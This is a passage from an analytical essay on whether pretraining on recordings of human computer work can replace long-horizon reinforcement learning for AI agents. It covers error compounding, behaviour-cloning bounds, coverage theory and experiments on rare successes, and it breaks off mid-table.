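Some contractors are asked for past work without any record of how they did it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, based on a report in Wired, describes contractors submitting a real request from a past job and the file they produced in response. The developer gets a task and a good answer, much as the biologist's paper gave a question and a result.

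Detailed recordings of freelancers' computer work may also exist. The privacy group noyb has complained to European regulators that Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that researchers found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. These are allegations, and they don't show that anyone has trained an agent on the recordings.

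### How many projects fit in the recordings

Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* claims that FDM-1 has moved computer use from a shortage of data to a shortage of computing power. That could be true of single actions and false of long projects. The test recordings in VideoAgentTrek contain 20,282 actions in 23 hours, or about 880 an hour. If a month-long project takes one person 160 hours, it contains about 141,000 actions. The same recordings then yield very different numbers of examples:

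| Recordings | Hours | Month-long projects, at most | Single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek's tutorials, after filtering | 7,377 | 46 | 6.5 million |
| Standard Intelligence's contractor recordings | 40,000 | 250 | 35 million |
| Standard Intelligence's video collection | 11 million | 69,000 | 9.7 billion |
| A company recording 10,000 employees for a year | 19.2 million | 120,000 | 17 billion |

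The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb was that networks learn well from a billion examples. The two largest collections easily exceed that if each action counts as an example. Recording a billion month-long projects, however, would take 160 billion hours, or about 83 million people recording every working hour for a year. Since that is impractical, pretraining on these recordings can substitute for long-horizon reinforcement learning only if single actions are informative about whole projects.

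Most of those actions are routine, though. If someone makes 20 important decisions about direction in a month-long project, 69,000 projects contain about 1.4 million such decisions. That could be plenty for learning a general habit, given that Gandhi and colleagues taught a model to check its work and backtrack with a few million words. Spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, those decisions would come to 1,400 per occupation, and the contractors' 250 projects would provide only five per occupation.

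The table also overcounts projects. Lu and colleagues selected from 55,000 videos that averaged about 11 minutes, so nearly 900 of them add up to 160 hours without containing a single month-long project. Recording employees would solve this, but several people usually share a large project. If five people work on each, the company's 120,000 projects become 24,000, and a developer would have to link the five recordings to make sense of any of them.

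Even a complete recording may be too long for a model to use at once. FDM-1's video format fits about 1 hour and 40 minutes into a million tokens, so a month-long project of 160 hours would take about 96 million. A model with a million-token context window could use only about the last 1% of the recording when predicting an action at the end of the month. If the reason for that action came from the first week, the model would need notes or some other form of memory to use it.

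## Whether learning single steps adds up to competence over a long task

A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will usually fail a 1,000-step task if every mistake is fatal, but will usually succeed if it can notice and repair most of its mistakes. The argument's third premise, that a model which learns a process step by step becomes competent at the whole task, therefore depends largely on whether the model also learns to recover. Theorists have shown that errors need not accumulate as badly as they once feared, though under conditions that web text mostly doesn't meet. In tests from 2025, models that reasoned before answering followed long plans far better than models that didn't. But developers had trained many of those reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so the results don't clearly support the argument that pretraining can substitute for it.

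### If every mistake is fatal

Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, regardless of what happened at other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through H steps is

(1 − ε)^H

With ε at 0.001, the model succeeds at a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. A tenfold lower error rate raises that to 90%. At the 880 or so actions an hour found in recordings of office work, the engineer's 40-hour week on the online shop would contain about 35,000 actions, which is much more demanding:

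| Mistakes per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 35,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically zero | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 3% | 6,931 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 70% | 69,314 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for length. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the success rate wanted, then

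H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from this that halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can do. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step looks like a small gain on a test of short questions, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially, as METR's measurements suggest it has (see *How much reinforcement learning frontier models still receive*).

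### Repairing mistakes

The double charge didn't ruin the engineer's project, because she found it on Wednesday. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 steps but notices and repairs 99 out of every 100, only one step in 100,000 leaves a lasting mistake. Here, this has the same effect as making a hundred times fewer mistakes. It moves the model from the second row of the table to the last, raising its chance of finishing the week's work from practically zero to 70%.

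Repairs can also take a while. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. If a system goes off track with probability ε at each step and gets back with probability r, its chance of being on track after H steps is

r / (ε + r) + [ε / (ε + r)] × (1 − ε − r)^H

The second term shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, leaving only the first. If ε is 0.001 and r is 0.01, so that a repair takes about 100 steps, the chance levels off at 91%. If r is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^H. Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits systems that have a program to check their output, but reports no results.

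Some mistakes can't be repaired. If the engineer had released the faulty feature and the shop had billed 4,000 customers twice, correcting the code wouldn't have undone the double billing. The simple formula still applies to irreversible mistakes, so even a low rate of them matters over a long task.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is also doubtful. At one mistake per 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step attempt contains one mistake on average. If mistakes are independent, 37% of attempts contain none. If they cluster so that one attempt in ten contains ten mistakes, the other 90% contain none. Clustering is plausible, since one false belief about how the shop stores its orders could cause ten errors, and it would make complete successes more common. But the error rate can also climb during an attempt, and there is a specific reason to expect this with behaviour cloning.

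### Leaving the demonstrated path

In recordings of good drivers, the car stays near the middle of the lane. If a policy cloned from these recordings drifts a little to the left, it sees a view of the road that none of them contain. It is then more likely to steer badly, which takes it further from its data, a problem called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let ε be the chance that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and let each wrong step cost at most 1. In the worst case, a clone that goes wrong at step t also gets all the remaining H − t steps wrong. Adding up over every step at which the trouble could start gives roughly

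Σₜ ε(H − t) ≈ εH² / 2

and their bound is the slightly looser εH². Take ε at 0.001 and a task of 100 steps. A clone that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average, while one that never recovered would make about 5. For a task of 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000 mistakes, so it no longer rules anything out.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic growth does occur in some problems. They also offer a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The clone drives, and an expert labels each situation it gets into with the action she would have taken there. The trainer adds these labels to the data, trains a new clone and repeats the process. The extra cost is then at most

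uεH

where ε is now the error rate in the clone's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can get the car back in its lane within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

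If even the expert couldn't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as H, and the growth is quadratic again. This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which shows that in the worst case a method that can query the expert does no better than plain behaviour cloning.

On-policy distillation follows the same idea as DAgger, with a teacher model as the expert. In pretraining, nobody labels the model's own mistakes, so the model has to learn from the recoveries that people happened to record.

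On those terms, OpenAI's behavior-cloned Minecraft model could complete the roughly 970 actions needed to make a crafting table, though far less often than people did. Its mistakes evidently didn't always stop it from finishing, but it was still far from competent at a task lasting less than a minute.

Imitation learning may be harder for robots than for programs that type. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions can vary by any small amount, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps rather than quadratically. Tokens and keypresses come from a fixed list, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

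### A guarantee that doesn't mention length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more favourable result. Their clone learns with logarithmic loss, which penalises it by −log π(a | s) for the action a that the expert took in situation s. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning she always does the same thing in the same situation, and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1. After n recorded episodes, the clone's average reward falls short of hers by at most

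2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the recordings were unrepresentative enough to break the guarantee. The horizon H doesn't appear in the formula.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert at some point in 10% of episodes. The chance that it matches her throughout 100 recorded episodes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Training will therefore almost certainly reject it, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 100,000. The more candidates there are (the larger |Π| is), the more episodes it takes to be confident of rejecting all the bad ones. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall didn't grow as episodes got longer.

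This is consistent with the older bound, in which Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. But longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, and a clone that matches all of them has to make fewer errors per step. Part of the difference also comes from the scoring, since the older bound allows a loss of up to 1 at every step, so the maximum total loss grows with the length of the task.

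The guarantee depends on conditions that pretraining on web text meets only in part:

| Condition | Pretraining on web text |
|---|---|
| The total reward has a limit that doesn't rise with length | Holds for a project that either works or doesn't |
| The complexity of the policy class doesn't grow with length | Roughly holds, since one network handles every step |
| Some setting of the network reproduces the expert | Doubtful, because people act on things the text leaves out |
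| The expert is deterministic | Fails, because different people continue the same text differently |
| Each of the n recordings is a complete episode by an expert | Rarely holds for work that takes weeks |

If a developer trained a separate policy for each step, log |Π| would grow with the number of steps, and the bound would again depend on the horizon. A language model avoids this by using the same parameters for every token. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters still has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the bound gives no guarantee until n exceeds about 22 billion episodes. Networks learn from far less data than this implies, so the theorem is more useful for explaining how data needs change with the horizon than for predicting how much data is needed.

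The engineer's eleven-minute pause breaks two of the conditions. She changed her design partly because of something a colleague said at lunch, and another engineer looking at the same screen might have carried on. The model has no record of that conversation, so no setting of the network can reproduce her choice, and the choice is effectively random given the model's inputs. Foster and colleagues also cover experts who act partly at random. The bound can still be independent of the horizon, but the shortfall then generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes instead of twice as many.

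The condition on complete episodes is the hardest to meet. The theorem's n counts whole episodes, so millions of single steps from different projects don't add to it, and even the largest collection of screen video contains at most 69,000 month-long projects. The error bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, but longer tasks need longer recordings. This still helps the argument for pretraining, because people have already done the work in those recordings and a model can learn far more from one recording than from a pass-or-fail score. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a model that learned from fragments.

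### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known use of the fatal-mistake formula is an argument against language models. LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, made it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. The argument concerns "autoregressive" models, which produce one token after another, each based on those before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, or 50 words. On his slide, LeCun calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

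Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. LeCun has kept his conclusion, though, and repeated it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

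The most common reply is that models correct themselves. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model which writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of ending with a correct answer can therefore rise as well as fall as the model works. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes an early error as one that the model cannot roll back, which is true in the sense that a model normally can't delete tokens. But the model can write that the last step was wrong and continue from there.

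LeCun's definition of e allows for this to some extent. If an answer that makes a mistake and then corrects it still counts as correct, the mistake didn't take it outside the set of correct answers. But e then covers only mistakes that can't be corrected. There is no obvious reason for that rate to be constant, or anywhere near 1%, and the formula can't show that models are doomed until someone measures it.

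Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue instead that most tokens carry little risk. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If these key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others practically never, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. They avoid this by assuming that the number of key decisions levels off as a text gets longer. They haven't fitted the model to data, and the assumption looks doubtful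 for a long project, where each week tends to bring new decisions.

The forum discussion contains a more careful version of LeCun's worry that doesn't assume mistakes are fatal. If a model's predictions differ from human writing by an average of d per token (the same kind of divergence as in the penalty used for Minecraft), then a typical text of n tokens from the model is roughly exp(nd) times less likely under the distribution of human writing than under the model's own. With d at 0.01, a text of 1,000 tokens is about 22,000 times less likely. The longer the model writes, the further it gets from anything in its training data, and the more it has to generalise. Another participant objects that an improbable text can still make sense. Two engineers who build the same feature will write very different code, and both versions can work.

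The participant who defends LeCun's worry thinks that much depends on which mistakes people correct in public. This participant thinks models will probably always keep writing grammatically, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. The participant expects much more trouble where "thinking is not done in public", as in scientific papers. The biologist's yeast paper fits that prediction, since it leaves out her setbacks. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2, because a model trained on single steps needs records of recoveries to learn from.

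### Following a plan for many steps

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up in a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain them. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the totals after the two words are 12 and −18.

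Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones.

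Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over mistakes alone don't explain the decline. To find the cause, they altered the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors the models made, and using larger models did not eliminate this effect.

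Next-token prediction may itself teach a model to make more mistakes once it has made some, whereas people usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it. A page with several wrong sums was probably written by someone careless, so the best prediction is that the next sum will be wrong too. The training that gives a model feedback at every step therefore also teaches it to continue a pattern of mistakes, even when the mistakes are its own.

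Qwen models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested this way managed more than six. With it, the leading models of 2025 did far better:

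| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in about 10,000 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,900. This difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step is enough to produce a fivefold difference in the length of task the models can complete.

Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after one wrong total, so a model gets no credit for correcting a mistake. Their task also supplies the plan, whereas the engineer had to invent one and then replace it. To see whether models get stuck on their own errors in more realistic work, the researchers read records of failed attempts by AI agents. They judged that a similar pattern occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online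 store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of finishing. The percentages are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step was the mistake.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement from reasoning came from reinforcement learning. The Qwen reasoning models had been trained with it, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that it may have shifted them from continuing a text towards succeeding at a task. But the reasoning models also worked without seeing their earlier reasoning, and removing old turns from the record helped a model that answered without reasoning first. Asking models to write out their reasoning also lengthened the lists they could handle. Instructing them to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Some ran out of room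 for text, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

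## How a pretrained start reduces the number of episodes needed

A model that gets only a pass-or-fail score at the end of each episode learns nothing until one of its attempts succeeds. Pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the reinforcement learning needed if it brings the first success after a hundred attempts instead of a hundred million. The argument's fourth premise, that a model with competence learned from human records needs little reinforcement learning, depends on this effect. There is good evidence for the premise when the model can already do a task occasionally. When the model never succeeds, developers have to add easier tasks or partial credit, and both require more reinforcement learning.

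### Waiting for the first success

If developers compare each attempt with its group's average, a group of 16 failed attempts produces no update, because every result equals the average. This is still true if failures score −1 instead of 0, since the average is then −1 too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a task with no correct attempt contributes no update under any of four such algorithms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps.

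If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For episodes of 100,000 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of success, p | Attempts until the first success | Tokens generated | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 10¹³ | 1 in 6 million |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 10⁷ | 15% |

Ord assumes that GPT-4's entire pretraining used about 10¹³ tokens. In the top row, a developer would have to generate that many tokens, on average, to succeed once at one task. About 37% of the time, there is still no success after 1/p attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts.

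Each success makes the next more likely, so later successes come faster. If every success doubled p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of attempts would be 1/p + 1/(2p) + 1/(4p) and so on, or 2/p in total. Half of those would be needed to get the first success.

Pretraining can increase p a million-fold without a huge improvement at any one step. Suppose that the engineer's online shop project depends on eight decisions and that one wrong choice ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 10% of the time succeeds once in 100 million attempts. If pretraining raises that to 56%, it succeeds about once in 100. An untrained network would do far worse than either, because a network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of typing a particular ten-token command. The random network in Minecraft failed for the same reason.

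*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests how the starting probability of success affects reinforcement learning on a problem from the AIME mathematics competition. An unmodified Qwen model stalled at a success rate near 10% because it rarely produced the full chain of reasoning. When the researchers first trained the model on the correct derivation, reinforcement learning quickly raised the rate to about 85%. Training on the derivation nearly gives away the answer, so the experiment shows that the starting probability matters but not that ordinary pretraining would make it high enough.

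A better start reduces the number of episodes without making each one shorter. Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour and a half would take a million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour project would take about 27 million tokens, and a hundred attempts would take 2.7 billion. The value of p is also likely to be lower for a project that long than for a short task.

### Coverage

The probability that a pretrained model gives to good complete answers is known as its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model with the distribution that produced its training data. Their coverage profile is the chance that, for a prompt x and response y drawn from the data, the data distribution gives the response at least N times the probability that the model does:

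Cov_N = P[π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N]

A lower value is better because it means the model badly underrates a smaller share of the data. Suppose engineers use one of three designs to handle customers who switch plans, with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, while a model gives these designs probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%. The model underrates the last design by a factor of 100 and the others hardly at all. Cov₁₀ is therefore 10%, and Cov₁₀₀₀ is zero.

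In best-of-N sampling, a model answers the same prompt N times and a checker keeps the highest-scoring answer. If only the rarest design avoids the double charge, ten attempts will include it about 1% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to succeed and that the method can fail without it.

Reinforcement learning begins by sampling from the same model, so coverage determines how soon the first rewards arrive. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), identify coverage as essential for finding good responses with a feasible amount of computation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that later progress depends on the coverage of the policy as it changes, which may get worse during training. The forgetting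 that Wołczyk and colleagues found in NetHack is an example of this danger.

### Why longer answers need not have worse coverage

The KL divergence between the data and a model is the average of log(π_data / π_model) over complete responses. It adds up over the tokens, so an average gap of 0.01 per token comes to 1,000 over a response of 100,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues show that for a shortfall of at most ε, it is enough to take about

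N ≈ exp(KL / ε)

attempts. For long answers this number is absurdly large, which would be terrible news for the fourth premise if models really needed that many.

Pretrained models often need far fewer episodes than their divergence would imply, because divergence is an average and can be large even when most responses are fine. Suppose a model predicts 99% of documents perfectly, but in the other 1% it gives every token half the probability it should. The divergence is 6.9 if the documents are 1,000 tokens long and 693 if they are 100,000. Cov₁₀₀₀ is 1% in both cases, because it measures the share of documents the model badly underrates, regardless of how far it underrates each one.

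Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. For a model that fits n training responses as well as possible, and leaving out constant factors, the result has the form

Cov_N ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse

C_fine grows with the number of candidate models that training has to tell apart and shrinks as n increases. C_coarse counts only candidates that differ by very large factors, so it tends to fall as N rises. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of a response, because of how the scoring rule works. When a model gives a training response 1/N or less of its true probability, the rule penalises it by at least log N more than the true distribution. A model that often does this fits the data worse than a better candidate, so training rejects it.

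As in Foster and colleagues' theorem about behaviour cloning, n is the number of complete responses, not fragments of them. Chen and colleagues' bound for large models can also depend indirectly on length, because it depends on the amount of real variation in a response, which is roughly the number of tokens where the text could have gone several ways. This number can be much smaller than the length, but it probably still grows as projects get longer.

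To test the theory, the researchers trained small language models to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes arranged in layers, and the model had to write out a path from start to finish. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was possible. In another 5%, half the layers had two usable nodes, and the correct choice depended on nodes throughout the graph, according to a rule the models couldn't learn from the available data. In the remaining 1%, the researchers chose the training path at random from 16 valid ones. At the end of training, the divergence was proportional to the number of layers, but coverage was about the same for all three lengths.

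The experiment confirms that coverage and divergence can behave differently, though Chen and colleagues designed the task to show this. It also shows how an average over the data can hide failures on a small part of it. In the difficult 5% of graphs, a model that guesses at each fork finds the intended path once in 16 attempts with 8 layers, but once in 4,096 with 24. Coverage over the whole collection barely reflects this, because those graphs can contribute at most 5% to it. If long projects are a small and difficult part of human text, a model could have excellent coverage overall and still need an exponentially growing number of attempts at them.

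In another experiment, coverage got worse while the divergence kept improving. The researchers continued training a model on a 90:10 mixture of two kinds of graph, which followed opposite rules and which the model couldn't tell apart. Halfway through, the model covered both kinds, but with more training it fit the common kind better and lost coverage of the rare one. A model with lower prediction error is therefore not always a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

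Developers can't check coverage directly because nobody knows the true probability of each response in human text. *TailSFT* (2026) instead uses pass@k with a large k. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem describes a model that fits its data as well as possible, but real training only approaches that fit through many small updates. Chen and colleagues also analysed plain stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each example or small batch. In a simplified model, they found cases where the number of steps needed for good coverage grows in proportion to response length. Some prompts produce updates that grow with response length, so the trainer has to use small steps, which slows learning from the other prompts.

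Rescaling each batch's update to limit its size removes this dependence in the same simplified model. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, does something similar, and Chen and colleagues speculate that it may have the same benefit. They haven't proved this or analysed a full-sized network.

The other limit, which matters more for the argument, is that Chen and colleagues assume the data distribution already contains good responses to the task, because next-token prediction is unlikely to cover a task that the data doesn't. If the data gives a correct response 10% of the time, a model that reproduces the data well will also succeed fairly often. But if nobody wrote down how to decide when to abandon a line of yeast research, even a model that matches the data perfectly is unlikely to make that decision well. The fourth premise therefore depends on the second, that human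 records contain the process.

### How far ahead a learner has to search

Episodes of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) try to explain why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. Their effective horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that a learner must search exhaustively before it can judge the rest by taking random actions. Cotra's effective horizon is a different measure, the amount of data needed to judge a change to a model.

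They define it with a simple algorithm. At each step, the learner tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence, it finishes the episode m times by following an exploration policy, which by default chooses at random. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. The effective horizon h combines the two settings:

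h = k + log_A m, so the total is T²Aʰ

In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, so the learner has to try almost every sequence and the number of steps grows with A^T. If each correct action instead adds a point to the score, h is small and grows only slowly with the length of the episode. h stays small even if the learner gets all its points at the end, because random play after a good action still leads to a better average total than random play after a bad one. Delayed feedback is therefore much less damaging when the final score reflects partial success, which Cotra's single multiplier doesn't account for.

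A pretrained policy can replace random play. In the earlier worst case, there are 10 possible actions, 50 steps and a reward for only one sequence. With k = 1, the learner tries every action for one step and leaves the other 49 steps to the policy. Random play gets those 49 right once in 10⁴⁹ attempts, so h is about 50. A pretrained policy that chooses correctly half the time at each step needs about 560 trillion attempts, so h is about 16. At 90% accuracy, it needs about 175 attempts, and h is a little over 3. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of steps at any fixed accuracy, but much more slowly than with random play.

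Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with real training in 155 environments, taken from Atari games, other video games and simple grid worlds. Its predictions of how much experience PPO, a standard algorithm, would need had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amounts, against 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 82 of the environments, they also started PPO from policies trained on human data or transferred from similar environments. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how these starts would change the amount of experience needed. This supports the mechanism, though it doesn't mean that pretraining always helps.

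In all 155 environments, the same actions always produce the same results, and no episode lasts more than 200 steps. The measure also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one. Language models rely heavily on generalisation, so they may need fewer episodes than the theory predicts.

### Rare successes in pretrained models

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, provided early evidence that pretrained models can sometimes solve problems they almost always get wrong. They sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem and counted how many problems had at least one correct answer:

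| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M on MATH, competition problems | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests, programming problems | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, software faults | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

Pythia-160M's score on MATH is remarkable for such a tiny model, but it may be misleading. The test checks only the final answer, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will get many short numerical answers right by luck. Brown and colleagues looked for lucky guesses by reading 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and found over 90% valid. But those chains came from a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier school problems. On the problems Llama solved least often, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three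 of the other four were for a question with a wrong answer key.

A program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck, so Gemma's 7.1% is more convincing. The Pythia models' complete failure on the same test fits the coverage theory, since Brown and colleagues suspect these models had less code in their training data. The DeepSeek result involves more realistic work, with many steps per attempt, but its developers had already trained that model further after pretraining.

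Brown and colleagues also found that, on a logarithmic scale of attempts, the curves for models in the same family had similar shapes but different starting positions. A stronger model therefore needs fewer attempts by about the same factor, whether the target is 10% of the problems or 50%. This roughly matches the fourth premise, at least for tasks that fit into a single answer. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning then adds skills or only makes rare successes common. The section *Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or strengthens existing ones* covers that question, using pass@k comparisons from before and after training.

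### Tasks the model never completes

If p is effectively zero, better methods of assigning credit may not help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find its way through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found the right path, either with ordinary reinforcement learning or with three other methods meant to encourage variety or reward useful steps. One of these methods scores a step by comparing several attempts to finish the task from before the step with several from after it, so the step scores zero if every attempt fails. All four methods worked on a smaller graph that the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

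Adding easier graphs solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training examples had five branches of five nodes, the model also learned the ten-branch graphs. A model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones.

Some easier graphs didn't help. After training that included graphs with only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a larger graph and then gave up. With paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer and never practised going back after a dead end. Mixing graphs of every available difficulty worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which ones will help. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only this artificial task. The method also still needs some tasks that the model can already do.

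Partial credit is another way to help a model learn when it almost never solves the whole task. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on an old factory-building game and invented a programming language for them, so that no model could have seen solutions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test puzzles in one group, even with 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000, though not necessarily at zero. Training stalled when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

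The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one in 10,000 passing every test. At that point the researchers went back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. At 768 attempts per step, the model made about 350,000 attempts during those 450 steps. Reinforcement learning taught the model a task it had never been able to do, but this required a large number of attempts and a grader that gave partial credit.

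The online shop's automated tests could supply that kind of partial credit, but the biologist has no comparable test for half of a discovery. For her work, a developer would have to rely on easier tasks, perhaps training a model on day-long projects before week-long ones. If the model succeeds at 50% of day-long tasks, and a week consists of five independent ones, it will complete a week about once in 32 attempts. At a 1% success rate, it will do so about once in 10 billion. But the days of a real project aren't independent. The engineer spent Wednesday discovering that her earlier design was wrong, and a model that always starts the day with sound work never practises finding such mistakes.

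## Whether imitation can exceed its demonstrations

A model trained only to imitate people can make fewer mistakes and cover more subjects than any one of them. It can sometimes also combine knowledge from different people. There is little evidence that it can invent a method nobody has used, and researchers disagree about whether it can keep learning during a long job, as people do.

The counterargument to relying on human records has three premises:

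1. A perfect imitator reproduces the distribution of its data. If 30% of engineers choose a certain design in a certain situation, the model chooses it 30% of the time.
2. Skills that nobody has shown are absent from that distribution.
3. Some long tasks need such skills.

Conclusion: a model can learn those tasks only by trial and error, over their full length.

Going beyond the demonstrations can mean several things, and they aren't equally hard. In the engineer's online shop project, they would look like this:

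| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| More reliable than any demonstrator | The model designs subscriptions the way good engineers do, with fewer slips |
| Broader than any one demonstrator | It also gets the sales tax and the refund terms right |
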